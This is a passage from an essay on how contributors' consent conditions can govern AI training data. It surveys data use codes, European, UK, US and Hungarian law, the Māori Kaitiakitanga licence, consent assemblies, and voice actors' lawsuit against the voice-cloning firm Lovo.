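An institution has several ways to hold researchers to the terms on its consent form. An ethics committee judges whether a project is acceptable, and an access committee decides whether to approve the applicant. The recipient then signs a data use agreement, which typically states the approved purpose, forbids attempts to identify people and requires security measures. Recipients can still break these agreements, as the UK Biobank breach showed. Most of the agreements were written for datasets, although the US National Institutes of Health now also restricts the sharing of some model weights.

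Software can do part of the checking. The Data Use Ontology, the standard vocabulary of permitted uses, gives each common restriction a code. Staff translate a consent form into these codes and attach them to the dataset. An applicant describes the project in the same terms, and a program compares that description with the dataset's codes.

Suppose Joan's form allows lupus research by non-profit organisations with ethics approval, and also includes her own two conditions. A university team applies to train a model that predicts kidney damage in people with lupus.

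| What the form says | Code attached to the data | What the university declares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lupus research only | Disease-specific research: lupus | Kidney damage in lupus | Match |
| No companies | Not-for-profit organisations only | A university | Match |
| Ethics approval | Ethics approval required | Approval attached | Match |
| No misrepresentation of Joan | None | Nothing to compare | Committee decides |
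| A person reviews each decision | None | Nothing to compare | Committee decides |

The disease codes form a hierarchy, so the program can recognise lupus kidney disease as a kind of lupus. A drug company with the same project would fail on the second row. The vocabulary also has a code that rules out research to develop methods, including software and algorithms, which the archive could use to exclude all AI developers. But the codes cover only the project and the applicant, so Joan's conditions would have to be written into the data use agreement in ordinary words. The committee would have to find out whether the developer was keeping them.

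A German clinic already runs a simpler version of this arrangement. Richter, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *High Patient Willingness to Grant Broad Consent for Real-World Data Use*, describe a platform that collects patients' records for research, including analysis by AI. They offered its consent form to 390 people at a rheumatology clinic in Düsseldorf, and 292 signed. The form had eight yes-or-no items, and the platform treats a blank as a no. One person withdrew after five months. Among the remaining 291 people, 281 agreed to the general use of their data and 277 to the use of genetic data. Six signed without ticking anything, so the platform is not allowed to use their data.

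A use and access committee oversees requests. If a company wanted genetic data to train a model of lupus, the platform could supply data only from patients who had agreed to both general and genetic use. Patients also have to renew their consent after five years for the platform to keep collecting new data, but they agree that it may use the data it already has for thirty years.

Richter and colleagues read these figures as strong acceptance of a governed platform, including its commercial users. The form can't quite show that, because patients had to accept or refuse universities and companies together in the general item. When the Australian studies asked about companies separately, far fewer people agreed. *Rethinking broad consent in the age of genomic AI* (Nogel, 2026) cites a review of American studies with a similar pattern. Support for broad consent was often higher when it was the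 only option, and fell when people could choose in more detail or when companies would have access.

### What the law allows now

European law allows broad consent within limits. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, consent must be specific. Recital 33, part of the explanatory preamble, allows people to consent to areas of research, because scientists cannot always identify their purposes fully when they collect data. The European Data Protection Board, which promotes consistent application of the GDPR, has said that this does not let researchers use data for any unspecified purpose. Its draft Guidelines 1/2026, published for consultation in April 2026, call for a clearly defined research domain, continuing transparency and an effective right to withdraw. Nogel points out that the draft is not binding, and stresses the Board's distinction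 between agreeing to take part in research and consenting to data processing under the GDPR. A hospital might need Joan's agreement for ethical reasons but process her records on a legal ground other than consent.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moved broad consent from a preamble into statute. The provision, which has applied since February 2026, lets people consent to an area of scientific research before its purposes can be fully identified. The request must meet recognised ethical standards and, so far as the purposes allow, let people agree to only part of the research, which gives contributors back some choice. Commercial work counts if it can reasonably be described as scientific research, so it is debatable whether a developer that is mainly building a product qualifies.

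In the United States, the Common Rule governs federally supported research on people. Since 2018 it has permitted broad consent to the later use of identifiable data and samples, for an indefinite period if the form says so. If someone refuses, an ethics board cannot afterwards waive the need for their consent to that use. But researchers can easily avoid this protection because, as Rothstein and colleagues explain, they may remove the identifying details and use the material without telling anyone. They therefore have little reason to ask for broad consent.

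The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code of research ethics, has no legal force of its own, but ethics committees around the world use it. The 2024 revision requires consent for storing identifiable data and for its foreseeable later use. Databases meant for many indefinite uses must follow the association's Declaration of Taipei, and an ethics committee must approve them and monitor their use. The Declaration of Taipei lets people change their consent or withdraw identifiable data at any time, but only for future uses.

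The European Health Data Space will change the position much more. This EU regulation has been in force since March 2025, but its chapter on secondary use, meaning any use beyond the patient's own care, applies only from 26 March 2029, and to genetic data from 2031. Each member state will then have a health data access body that issues permits for listed purposes, including research, public health and policy, and the training, testing and evaluation of AI systems. The regulation forbids using the data to advertise, to make discriminatory decisions or to set people's insurance terms. Users will work in a secure research environment, normally on anonymised data, and take away only approved results. A permit can last up to ten years and may be extended by ten more.

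These uses do not require a patient's consent. Patients may opt out, but member states may still allow some public-interest uses of their data. *Medical research with human samples and health data* (Bruns and Winkler, 2024) suggests that such an opt-out, with strong safeguards and good public information, could be a serious alternative to consent. This approach at least gives legal force to conditions that no single contributor could impose, such as the ban on advertising, and these conditions protect even people who never read a form.

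But the new permits may conflict with promises that biobanks have made. Grech and Pace describe a donor who gave broad consent to a biobank and later opts out under the Health Data Space. Another donor never opts out, but her biobank form forbids commercial research or transfers abroad. Grech and Pace argue that access bodies must be able to read and enforce such restrictions, and must not assume that a permit overrides them. Otherwise, a biobank that follows the law could break its promises to donors.

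### When the institution keeps all the flexibility

Broad consent can become very one-sided, as in Hungary. A 2025 law lets people consent once to current and future medical research of "national strategic significance", a category that covers much of medicine. Each project still needs ethics review and authorisation, and participants may withdraw. But they must be told before signing that they will never receive any results. An implementing decree also forbids re-identifying a coded sample to benefit the participant or a close relative.

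Nogel, a Hungarian legal scholar, argues that AI makes the rule against reporting findings to participants much harder to defend. A laboratory can run the same stored genome through a new model every year, and each run may produce a prediction that nobody could have made when the person enrolled. If a prediction of a serious, treatable condition were confirmed, researchers would have no way to tell the participant. Nogel calls the difference between what people gave and what others can later infer from it the "sample–data–inference gap". She accepts that researchers have good reasons not to pass on raw model output, which may be wrong. But a complete ban is harder to justify, since the German national scheme already allows feedback in exceptional cases without revealing identities to researchers. In a large German study, patients who understood broad consent better were more willing to take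 part and more opposed to a strict rule against reporting findings.

She proposes "bounded and reciprocal" consent. The consent form would describe the foreseeable uses of AI, including model training, and a public register would list each approved project before it used any data. She does not want researchers to ask again before every analysis, because that would exclude people they cannot trace. But a major change, such as a new main purpose for a model or a move into clinical care, would require a fresh review and sometimes a new choice for the participant.

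That trigger would fit Joan's case, since the company that adapted the model for clinics made the kind of change Nogel has in mind. But Nogel is writing about research institutions that still hold the data and must seek approval for each project. To apply it, Joan's archive would have to learn that a customer of its customer had changed the model's purpose, and an ordinary access procedure wouldn't provide that information.

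### A community as guardian

Some conditions protect a group more than any one of its members. If a few hundred speakers of a small language give a company their recordings, the company may be able to build a product that competes with everyone else who speaks the language. This can happen even though none of the speakers has wronged the others and each may have given valid consent. Communities with a history of losing control of their land and knowledge have reason to want a collective say in such decisions.

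Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that grew out of a tribal radio station. According to The Spinoff, it ran a competition in 2018 to collect recordings of spoken te reo Māori, the Māori language, so that it could build software to transcribe its archive. It received hundreds of hours of recordings within ten days. Te Hiku releases the resulting tools under what it calls a Kaitiakitanga licence, from the Māori word for guardianship.

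The licence names a guardian, whereas most name an owner. Te Hiku Media is the guardian of everything people record in its pronunciation app, Rongo. It may use the recordings to improve its own speech models, but only for purposes that accord with Māori protocol and help to preserve and promote the language. Outsiders who use its speech-processing service accept further conditions. Tahu Kukutai (2024) lists surveillance, tracking and building collections of Māori language data among the forbidden uses. Under the terms for Kaituhi, another tool built on the service, using it to make Māori datasets or language models is a direct violation. Te Hiku is therefore trying to control how others use the output of its models as well as the recordings, which few biobanks attempt.

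Others have begun to use the licence. With Te Hiku's permission, a New Zealand government digital lab made it the default for cultural content. Digital.govt.nz's *sharing cultural content made with the lab* says that staff will embed the wording in images, reports and videos so that the terms are not lost by accident. Embedding the wording does not settle whether a court would enforce the terms against a stranger who ignores them.

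The licence divides the authority to speak for the group. Te Hiku Media remains guardian of its service, but other organisations remain guardians of the data they send through it, and each decides whether Te Hiku may learn from that data. This limit is sensible because the language is a treasure that belongs to all Māori, and Te Hiku is a single regional organisation. When outsiders ask for access, Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* gives priority to Indigenous communities and to people who help them revive their languages.

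A speaker who wants the big technology companies to understand te reo can record herself for them, but she cannot release what her neighbours gave to Te Hiku. If she dislikes something Te Hiku itself does, she has to persuade Te Hiku to change it. Te Hiku describes the licence as "a work in progress" and will revise it as it sees the need, so contributors are trusting Te Hiku as guardian more than the licence's wording.

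### Consent by assembly

Most groups whose data trains AI have no equivalent of Te Hiku. People who once posted photographs on the same website share an interest but have no organisation or leaders. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose using a lottery to create a representative body for them.

One proposal for collective consent is based on citizens' assemblies, such as the one that considered abortion in Ireland. A regulator or a company would submit a written request for consent. The organisers, probably a data protection authority, would invite thousands of people at random. From those who volunteered, they would choose a panel of perhaps 30 to 200 that matched the population, possibly including its range of attitudes to privacy. Members would question the company and independent experts, then deliberate in small groups with a neutral facilitator. They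 could accept the use, reject it, or consent on conditions, such as limiting which companies may have the data or requiring them to delete it after a fixed time. Only positions with at least 75 per cent support would go forward. A new panel would meet if the technology or the law changed.

Kyi and colleagues imagine a case about AI training. A start-up offers to buy the images that people have uploaded to several platforms, whose users agreed to "sharing data with third parties". The panel includes people who never used the platforms, because they appear in other people's photographs, and the organisers hold a further assembly of women and racialised people. The panel refuses the offer because the users could not have had generative AI in mind when they agreed. Kyi and colleagues invented this outcome to illustrate the procedure, so it is not evidence of what a real panel would decide. Members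 of real citizens' assemblies do tend to agree with one another. In one study of the assemblies' proposals, three-quarters had the support of more than 90 per cent of members.

No one has yet run a consent assembly, and it is doubtful whether its decision would count as consent under current law. The GDPR requires each person's specific agreement, as Kyi and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that assemblies could instead recommend defaults that individuals accept or change, or that legislators could one day recognise an assembly's decision as a separate legal basis. They also worry that companies would try to influence the assemblies, and propose that a neutral party organise them.

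A decision can go forward even if up to a quarter of the panel disagrees, and millions of people who were never on the panel may disagree too. Kyi and colleagues would let anyone opt out, and would hold separate assemblies for groups with distinct concerns, such as children. An opt-out works tolerably well for website tracking, which can stop the next day, but for AI training it has to come before the training starts. It also doesn't help someone who appears in a stranger's photograph and has no account. Assemblies are meant to help such people because nobody can find them to ask. Joan's archive is better placed than a national assembly to handle objections because it has a list of its contributors. Before it sends anything to a developer, it can write to them all, wait a month, and leave out the recordings of anyone who says no.

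## The case that consent cannot govern what a model does

When Joan's archive leaves out the recordings of everyone who objects, it controls what goes into the developer's model. Some critics think consent cannot control anything beyond that. They argue that contributors cannot know what they are agreeing to, and that a model affects many people whom no archive contacted.

### What contributors cannot know

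Pistilli and Trevelin argue that generative AI creates a "consent gap" because it is uncertain what a trained model will produce. They contrast this with situations in which consent works well, such as an operation, where the patient knows roughly what the surgeon will do and when it will be over. They divide the gap into a scope problem, a temporality problem and an autonomy trap.

The scope problem is that people cannot know everything they are agreeing to. Many never even learn that developers are using their data. Clearview AI, for example, collected billions of photographs from social media and other websites for a facial recognition tool that police forces use. Nobody asked the people in the photographs, so the case shows little about what asking for consent could achieve. Pistilli and Trevelin's example of a voice actor who knowingly agreed to audiobook narration is a better test.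 The system could speak endless different sentences in the actor's voice, and even its developers cannot predict them. Pistilli and Trevelin conclude that such consent is not informed, and they doubt that it is specific enough for the GDPR.

The temporality problem arises because people consent at one moment, while a model stays in use and keeps changing. This makes withdrawal difficult. As developers continue to train and adapt the model, it moves further from what they described to the actor. A company that takes over the model often has no access to the original dataset, so it cannot ask the contributors for consent again. Synthetic speech also spreads online, where other developers may collect it as training data. Pistilli and Trevelin call this gradual weakening of the link between the original agreement and each later use "consent decay".

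Consent is supposed to help people run their own lives, but agreeing to training may leave them with fewer choices later, a problem called the autonomy trap. Pistilli and Trevelin mention people whose financial histories help build a lending model that then classes them as bad risks, making it harder for them to borrow or find housing. They also mention people whose synthetic voices lead listeners to believe they said things they would never say.

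The lending example does not really show a trap, because Joan's consent made almost no difference to what happened to her. If she had kept her financial history out of the training data, the lender could have trained the model on other borrowers and still scored her when she applied. Cloning her voice is different, because a good imitation depends on recordings of her. Consent therefore leads to the trap mainly when a model can represent a particular contributor. When a model only classifies people, a contributor is in much the same position as someone who gave no data.

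### Old datasets with mixed terms

For a long time, a technical limit helped keep the use of people's data close to what they had consented to. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* explains that older models of brain activity learned from recordings that experts had labelled, for instance as "seizure" or "non-seizure". A model trained on those labels could detect seizures and little else. Volunteers who gave recordings to an epilepsy study may not have known which company would use them, but the resulting product would probably relate to epilepsy.

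A brain foundation model is a general-purpose model that learns from unlabelled brain recordings by predicting hidden stretches of the signal, much as a language model predicts the next word. Developers can then adapt it to a new task with very few examples. One such model, BrainWave, needed only five to detect early Alzheimer's disease. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* describes a hypothetical case in which someone consents to the use of her recordings in future research, and a university team uses them to build a model for clinics. The team publishes the model, and a surveillance firm turns it into a product that monitors employees' stress and attention.

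The developers may also have combined recordings that people gave on different terms. The neurotechnology company Emotiv trained a model on recordings from Temple University Hospital together with its own data. The paper describes a hypothetical mixture of recordings from epilepsy patients who agreed to medical research, meditation app users who accepted broad reuse, and volunteers in a cognition study who agreed to research on treatments for cognitive decline. As an interim rule, it recommends that developers follow the strictest terms in the mixture.

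That rule works well for prohibitions, because a developer can obey any number of them by doing less. In the imagined mixture, it would still allow research on treating cognitive decline. But if the developer added a fourth dataset limited to epilepsy, there might be no permitted use left. Positive demands can also contradict each other. One contributor may insist that any model be open to everybody, while another insists that no company ever have it. Neither demand is stricter than the other, and no single model can satisfy both. The developer can still keep everyone's terms by leaving some datasets out, so mixed terms make conditions harder to meet but not impossible.

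### People who never contributed

A second argument would apply even if every contributor fully understood what they were agreeing to. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) gives the example of a supermarket that learns from its customers' data that 90 per cent of women who buy certain products will give birth within two months. Alice has withheld her own data to protect her privacy, but if she buys the same products, the supermarket can still apply the prediction to her. Other people's consent lets the supermarket infer something about Alice that she never agreed to reveal.

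In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2024), Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, a philosopher and a legal scholar, develop the same point with a medical case. A university hospital wants to improve the diagnosis of mental illness. Psychiatric patients volunteer their medical records and voice recordings, and researchers train a model that predicts depression from speech. The researchers then sell the model to an insurance company, which runs it on the voices of people who call for a quote. The volunteers wanted to help patients like themselves, but their recordings now help an insurer identify people like them and charge them more.

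The callers cannot rely on their own consent either. European data protection law applies when the insurer runs the model on a particular caller, but Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out that applicants often have to agree to the assessment or go without insurance. They think the danger begins earlier, when someone acquires a model that could assess almost anyone whose voice they can record.

Similar technology already exists. In slides on the US Food and Drug Administration's website, the company Kintsugi described software that analyses 20 seconds of a patient's speech during a call and alerts the clinician to signs of depression or anxiety, a process it called "invisible to the patient". According to AI Directory (2026), the company announced on 11 February 2026 that it was closing its commercial business and would release its voice models. Its founder, Grace Chang, wrote in *Kintsugi's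 Next Chapter* that the technology would move into the public domain, and asked people to "use it well". If it is in the public domain, an insurer is as free to use it as a clinic, and neither is bound by her request.

However, learning about people who took no part is also the normal aim of research. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) gives the example of a study linking smoking to cancer, which supports inferences about all smokers, including those who were not in it. Hardly anyone would say that the researchers needed every smoker's permission. For *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), 13 experts considered how to measure privacy in artificial records that imitate real ones, and 11 agreed that penalising accurate predictions about people outside a dataset would need a broader ethical framework. The insurance case seems wrong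 because the prediction is used against the caller, and a rule against that use would not depend on who supplied the data.

Contributors cannot consent on behalf of strangers, but their conditions can still protect strangers. If all the volunteers had forbidden commercial use and the hospital had enforced the ban, the callers would have been safe from this model. A single refusal would have achieved much less, because the researchers could have trained a similar model without that volunteer. A contributor's power to protect others therefore depends on how many contributors make the same demand and how hard they are to replace.

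### Limiting the model instead

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose what they call purpose limitation for models. Data protection law already requires organisations to state why they are collecting personal data, but it does not cover anonymous data, which may include a trained model. Their first rule would allow developers to train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. The second would stop anyone from training a model on a dataset unless they could show why the data was collected and keep to that purpose. The first rule would block the sale of the depression model to the insurer, and the second would stop the insurer from obtaining the hospital's anonymised recordings to train its own model.

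Developers would also have to assess how others might misuse a model. If the assessment found a high-risk use, they would have to register the model with a public authority and get permission before publishing its weights. The authority could instead require hosted access, in which people send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. Everyone who used a published model would still be bound by its stated purpose.

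This would spare contributors from having to trace their data through the supply chain. Joan would not need to discover that a clinic's software came from a model trained on her interviews, because each company in the chain would have its own duty to the regulator. But the proposal is closer to consent than it first appears. The model's purpose comes from the purpose of the data collection, which contributors often agreed to on a form. In those cases, the law would be enforcing the terms of their consent against companies that never dealt with them.

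A limit that only requires a model's use to match the purpose of its training data also gives strangers weaker protection. Suppose an insurer pays people to record their voices for assessing insurance risks, trains a depression model on the recordings, and uses it on callers. The limit would allow this because the use matches the stated purpose. Protecting callers would take a rule that forbids insurers to use such predictions, whatever the data was collected for. The European Health Data Space has a rule of this kind, a ban on using its data to set insurance terms, but it covers only data obtained through that system.

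General-purpose models are also a difficult fit, because their developers train them on material that people produced for countless reasons, mostly without thinking of AI. If a model may serve only purposes that match all of its training data, a general-purpose model might have no permitted use. But if the stated purpose can be as broad as "answering questions", the rule forbids almost nothing. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier criticise the GDPR for letting organisations judge for themselves whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one. A regulator would have to make the same awkward judgement for every model on the register.

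### Forbidding a use that nobody foresaw

Pistilli and Trevelin argue largely from the fact that nobody can foresee a model's outputs. That is a good reason to distrust a form that permits "any use", because the person signing it gives up protections without knowing what they are worth. It is a much weaker objection to prohibiting particular uses. If consent is a waiver of particular claims, the voice actor waived only those that would have barred audiobook narration, and did not need to foresee the hate speech to withhold consent to it.

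Permitting too much is also harder to undo than forbidding too much. If Joan forbids too much, she may hold up a project she would have liked, but the archive can go back and ask her. If she permits too much, the developer may already have trained and sold the model.

A contributor can forbid unforeseen uses by permitting only certain categories of use. *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* (2019) proposed the Montreal Data License, a set of standard terms for data that grants rights by category. Someone with research rights may reuse a trained model and its output only for research, and may not give the model to third parties. Someone with benchmark rights may not reuse the model or its output at all. A harmful use that nobody had thought of in 2019 would still fall outside both categories. Whether these terms bind a company that never accepted them is a separate legal question.

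The temporality problem also affects some conditions much more than others. It is serious for withdrawal, but a ban on cloning Joan's voice only requires people not to do something, so a developer could comply forever with her interviews still in the weights. Hutiri and colleagues propose software that would check requests and, by default, refuse any use of a person's work or likeness that the rights holder has not allowed. Neither the contributor nor the developer would have to predict the requests, but somebody who runs their own copy of the model could switch the software off.

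Pistilli and Trevelin say that the mismatch between consent and AI is conceptual as well as practical. Most of their evidence about prohibitions, however, concerns practical problems: a long chain of companies, no record of the original terms, and nobody able to notice a breach. These problems may be severe enough to make a condition worthless in practice, but better records or inspections could reduce them, which would not be true if conditions were incoherent. Pistilli and Trevelin end by favouring an account of consent as a waiver of normative expectations, with clear boundaries that developers must respect, and conditions fit easily within that account.

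One version of the objection survives because conditions can become unworkable when many contributors set them. Joan's interviews slightly changed weights that the model uses to answer everyone. If she forbids any use of her data in advertising, and the developer takes her literally, it can't let the model write advertisements for anyone. A developer could accept that from one contributor, but if a million contributors each forbade something different, it would have almost nothing left to sell and would probably exclude everyone who set such conditions. A ban on imitating Joan avoids this problem because it affects only requests for her voice or identity. Contributors could also agree on one short list of forbidden uses, although the group, rather than each person, would then set the conditions.

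### A model built for one task

The university team's model for predicting kidney damage in people with lupus would only take a patient's test results and return a probability. Joan could know before she agreed what kind of output it would produce, and it could not imitate her. The access committee could check the model's purpose against her terms before training began, and the team would have no reason to mix in material that people gave for unrelated projects. The scope problem largely disappears, and so does the part of the autonomy trap that depends on synthetic versions of a person.

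Joan could not foresee who would use the probability, or what they would use it to decide. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's depression model also does only one thing, and the insurer does not have to change it. The insurer sets a price using the same prediction that a doctor would use to offer treatment. Joan could forbid this with a short condition, such as "for patient care only", which would restrict one narrow product without affecting millions of unrelated requests. If she withdrew, retraining a small model without her data would also cost much less than retraining a large one.

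A narrow model may be the more dangerous kind for people outside the dataset, because its developers have already tested it on the sensitive prediction that an insurer or employer would want. Someone with lupus who has never heard of Joan's archive could pay more for insurance because of the kidney model. If the insurer broke Joan's condition, she might be able to complain to the archive. The person paying more was never a party to her agreement, so they would need a right of their own.

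## Whether contracts, licences and ownership make a condition binding

Joan, at least, has an agreement, but it protects her only if a court would enforce it against somebody. She could try to base a claim on contract, copyright or ownership of what she gave. Two voice actors in New York have tried all three against a company that built AI voices from their recordings.

### Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman

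Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice-over actors. By their account, which the federal judge J. Paul Oetken (2025) sets out in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, both sold recordings through Fiverr, an online marketplace for freelancers, to buyers who did not give their real names.

In October 2019 a buyer called "tomlsg" asked Sage to read what he described as test scripts for radio advertisements. When she asked what he would do with the recordings, he replied that they would stay inside the company and would "not require rights of any sort". She asked specifically about broadcasting, got the same answer, and delivered the recordings for $400. In May 2020 another anonymous buyer told Lehrman that he wanted recordings for internal, academic research. Lehrman asked for a guarantee that the scripts would not be used for anything else, and for confirmation that nobody would reuse them in a different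 order. The buyer gave him both in writing and paid $1,200.

Both buyers were working for Lovo, a company that sold text-to-speech software. In July 2023 the actors heard a podcast whose narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. Lovo was selling a clone of his voice under the name Kyle Snow and a clone of Sage's as Sally Coleman. When the actors' lawyers complained, Lovo replied that its use was "fully permissioned", that the two voices hardly sold, and that it had withdrawn them. The actors say Lovo kept offering them, and they sued in May 2024.

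Oetken's ruling of 10 July 2025 decided a motion to dismiss, a defendant's request to throw out a case before trial. At that stage the judge assumes that the facts the plaintiffs allege are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. No court has yet found that Lovo did what the actors describe.

The actors' contract claim survived. They alleged that they accepted the offers only on certain terms, the buyers agreed, the actors delivered and Lovo paid, which is enough to make a contract. Lovo argued that the agreements were void because they were not properly put in writing. New York's Statute of Frauds requires a signed written record of any agreement that cannot be completed within a year. The actors replied that their contracts covered only the delivery of some recordings, which was soon over. Oetken disagreed, because they accused Lovo of breaking limits on use that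 never expired.

The judge found, however, that the chat messages could count as the written record because they described the recordings, the price and the restrictions. It made no difference that Lovo's staff had used screen names, since New York accepts any symbol used with the intention of signing. Whether the messages would be enough was a question of fact for a later stage.

Almost every condition on AI training is indefinite in this way. Under the New York rule, an interviewer's spoken assurance to Joan would probably be unenforceable, but a text message repeating it might be enough. England abolished its version of the one-year rule in 1954, but a contributor there still has to prove what the interviewer told her.

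Lovo also relied on Fiverr's standard terms, which let buyers of voice-overs use them forever and for almost any purpose except advertising. Oetken thought it plausible that the private messages had narrowed those rights. How the messages affect the standard terms might depend on which the parties accepted first. Contributors who upload their work to a platform have usually accepted its standard terms before they think of setting their own, so the order could decide many cases.

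The actors alleged that Lovo had never meant to keep its word. Their fraud claim failed, partly because in New York, breaking an insincere promise made in a contract is a breach of contract, not a separate fraud. Their claim for conversion, the civil wrong of taking someone's property, also failed, because the state's statute on the use of a person's identity displaces it.

### What copyright and identity law added

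The actors' copyright claims show how little of a voice copyright protects. Sage could sue over a presentation to investors in which Lovo had played part of her recording. Neither actor could sue over the clones, because US copyright in a sound recording covers only the sounds on it. It does not stop anyone from making a new recording that imitates those sounds, however closely. The claim about training failed because the complaint never explained what training is, and Oetken could not tell which of the actors' rights Lovo might have infringed. He allowed the actors to rewrite the complaint.

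Trademark law did not help the actors either. A trademark identifies who is behind a product, but the actors were selling their voices as the product itself. Oetken compared them with Babe Ruth's daughters, who sued the publisher of a baseball calendar over photographs of their father. They lost because the photographs showed what was in the calendar and did not suggest who had made or endorsed it.

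The actors did much better under sections 50 and 51 of the New York Civil Rights Law, which forbid using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Oetken ruled that these sections already covered digital replicas of living people, rejecting Lovo's argument that the state had extended such protection only to people who had died. He also ruled that Lovo could not avoid the law by giving a clone a made-up name. Lovo's subscribers could be liable as well, although they had promised the actors nothing. A claim under the state's consumer protection law also survived, because Lovo had told subscribers that they were buying full commercial rights.

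This gives Joan's condition against misrepresentation some support that does not depend on a contract. If a company in New York advertised its software in her cloned voice, she could sue it directly, even if it had never heard of her archive. But the statute covers only commercial uses and exempts matters of public interest. The time limit for suing is one year, though Oetken thought that new clips might restart it. The statute does not govern whether a person reviews decisions in a clinic.

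The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, and Lovo again asked the court to dismiss the claim about training, according to *Lerhman v Lovo*, a case page on the AI litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Lovo went bankrupt before the hearing. Its *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) records that it filed on 27 May under Chapter 7, in which a trustee sells a company's property to pay its creditors. The filing automatically halted every lawsuit against Lovo and barred anyone from taking control of its property, which presumably includes its voice models.

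Oetken paused the case the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo declared assets of $245,224 and liabilities of $17,788. The liabilities figure can include very little for the actors' claims. The Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy* reports that by 18 June the court had listed the bankruptcy as a "no-asset" case, which means that creditors should expect little or nothing. Lehrman and Sage had written promises, evidence of a breach and a favourable ruling, but they may still get neither money nor a court order.

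### How far a contract reaches

Lovo dealt directly with the actors, whereas Joan has dealt only with her archive. A contract generally binds only the people who made it, a principle lawyers call privity. Joan can therefore sue the archive if it breaks its agreement with her, and the archive can sue the developer under the data use agreement, but neither Joan nor the archive has a contract with the clinic.

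Contracts usually extend conditions to later recipients through a flow-down clause, which obliges each recipient to impose the same conditions on the next. US health privacy rules require a limited version when hospitals share partly de-identified records for research under a data use agreement. The recipient must make its agents accept the same restrictions.

Suppose Joan's archive insists on such a clause requiring human review. The developer puts it into its contract with the software company, which puts it into its contract with the clinic. Two years later the clinic stops reviewing the software's suggestions. The clinic has broken only its contract with the software company, which has lost no money and would rather keep its customer. The developer may not know. The archive could complain to the developer, but the developer has met its obligation if its only duty was to pass the clause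 on.

The archive can address some of these problems in its contract with the developer. It can make the developer responsible for what its customers do, require reports, and reserve the right to end the agreement. One added sentence could also let contributors such as Joan sue the developer themselves. In England, a 1999 statute lets someone who did not sign a contract enforce a term if the contract expressly says so, and American courts recognise intended beneficiaries in a similar way.

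A chain of contracts can also fail in ways that are harder to fix. If one company leaves out the clause, it is in breach, but its customer has not agreed to the condition. Someone who downloads a leaked copy of the model has no contract with anyone. A clause about "the data and any copies of it" may not cover a model's weights, so an archive that wants its terms to apply to the model has to say so. Courts usually base damages for breach of contract on financial loss, and it is hard to say what Joan loses financially when a clinic fails to review a stranger's case.

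### Limits on a licence and promises within it

Someone who copies Joan's words without permission may infringe her copyright even if they never signed anything. Contributors would therefore be better protected if breaking a condition counted as copyright infringement, and US courts accept that it sometimes does.

A copyright licence permits something that would otherwise infringe. American judges call a term that limits this permission a condition, and a term that only adds a promise a covenant. A licensee who goes beyond a condition infringes copyright, while one who breaks a covenant only breaches a contract. Chadha's account of consent draws nearly the same distinction, between limiting a permission and receiving a promise in return for it. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment*, Judge Consuelo Callahan (2010) lists what a copyright owner can do if she proves infringement rather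 than breach of contract. She can claim the infringer's profits, or up to $150,000 per work without proving a loss, and can ask the court to stop the use and seize the copies. She can also pursue people downstream with whom she has no contract.

Two disputes about hobby software show how judges tell conditions from covenants. Robert Jacobsen managed a group of volunteers who wrote a free program for controlling model trains. Its licence let anyone copy, change and distribute the code "provided that" they marked their changes and met certain other terms. Matthew Katzer's company copied parts of the code into a commercial product and left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and any description of its changes. The trial judge treated these terms as mere promises. Judge Faith Hochberg overturned that decision on appeal in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008).

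The judge in Jacobsen's case relied partly on the licence's wording. It called its terms conditions, and under California law "provided that" normally introduces one. She also considered the terms' purpose. Anyone who received a copy with the notices intact could find Jacobsen's project and join it, which benefited him even though he charged nothing. Both sides admitted that there might be no way to calculate his loss in money, so the terms could be meaningless if the only remedy were damages for breach of contract. Contributors to AI training would face the same problem with nearly every condition they are likely to set.

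The second case limits this. Michael Donnelly sold Glider, a program that automatically played the early stages of the online game World of Warcraft. The game's maker, Blizzard, banned such programs in its terms of use. Playing the game copies its code into the computer's memory, so Blizzard argued that anyone who played with Glider was copying without permission. Callahan rejected this, holding that breaking a licence term counts as infringement only if the term is connected to one of the rights that copyright gives, such as the right to copy, adapt or distribute. Glider neither copied nor altered the game's code, so the ban was a covenant. Otherwise, she wrote, a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into infringement by making its licence conditional on avoiding that behaviour.

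She borrowed an example from an earlier case. A publisher licenses someone who promises not to read the last ten pages of a book to make one copy of it. He infringes copyright if he makes a hundred copies, but only breaks his promise if he makes one and reads it to the end, because copyright does not cover reading.

Joan's review condition would be a covenant however firmly she worded it, because a clinic that lets software decide without review is not copying, adapting or distributing her interviews. Her condition against misrepresentation has a better chance of limiting the licence if she attaches it to the copying. She could license developers to copy her recordings only to train models that cannot imitate her voice. A developer who copied them to build a voice clone would then be copying outside the licence, even though the clone's new sentences would not in themselves infringe.

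Judges also resist conditions that would undo a whole agreement. Callahan notes that courts read an unclear term as a covenant where they can, because a party that fails a condition can lose everything it had gained. This habit discourages the cancelling condition that Chadha describes, under which one careless clinic could retrospectively remove the developer's permission. Joan's form would have to state such a condition unmistakably, and a developer with a good lawyer would refuse to sign it.

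Callahan sent Blizzard's claim for interference with its contracts back for trial, and a claim of this kind could help an archive. Donnelly's company, in its role as a seller of bots, had never agreed to the terms of use, but by late 2005 it knew that players who used Glider were breaking them. Someone who knowingly helps others break a contract may be liable without being a party to it. An archive could make that knowledge easier to prove by publishing its terms and writing to companies that seem to be ignoring them.

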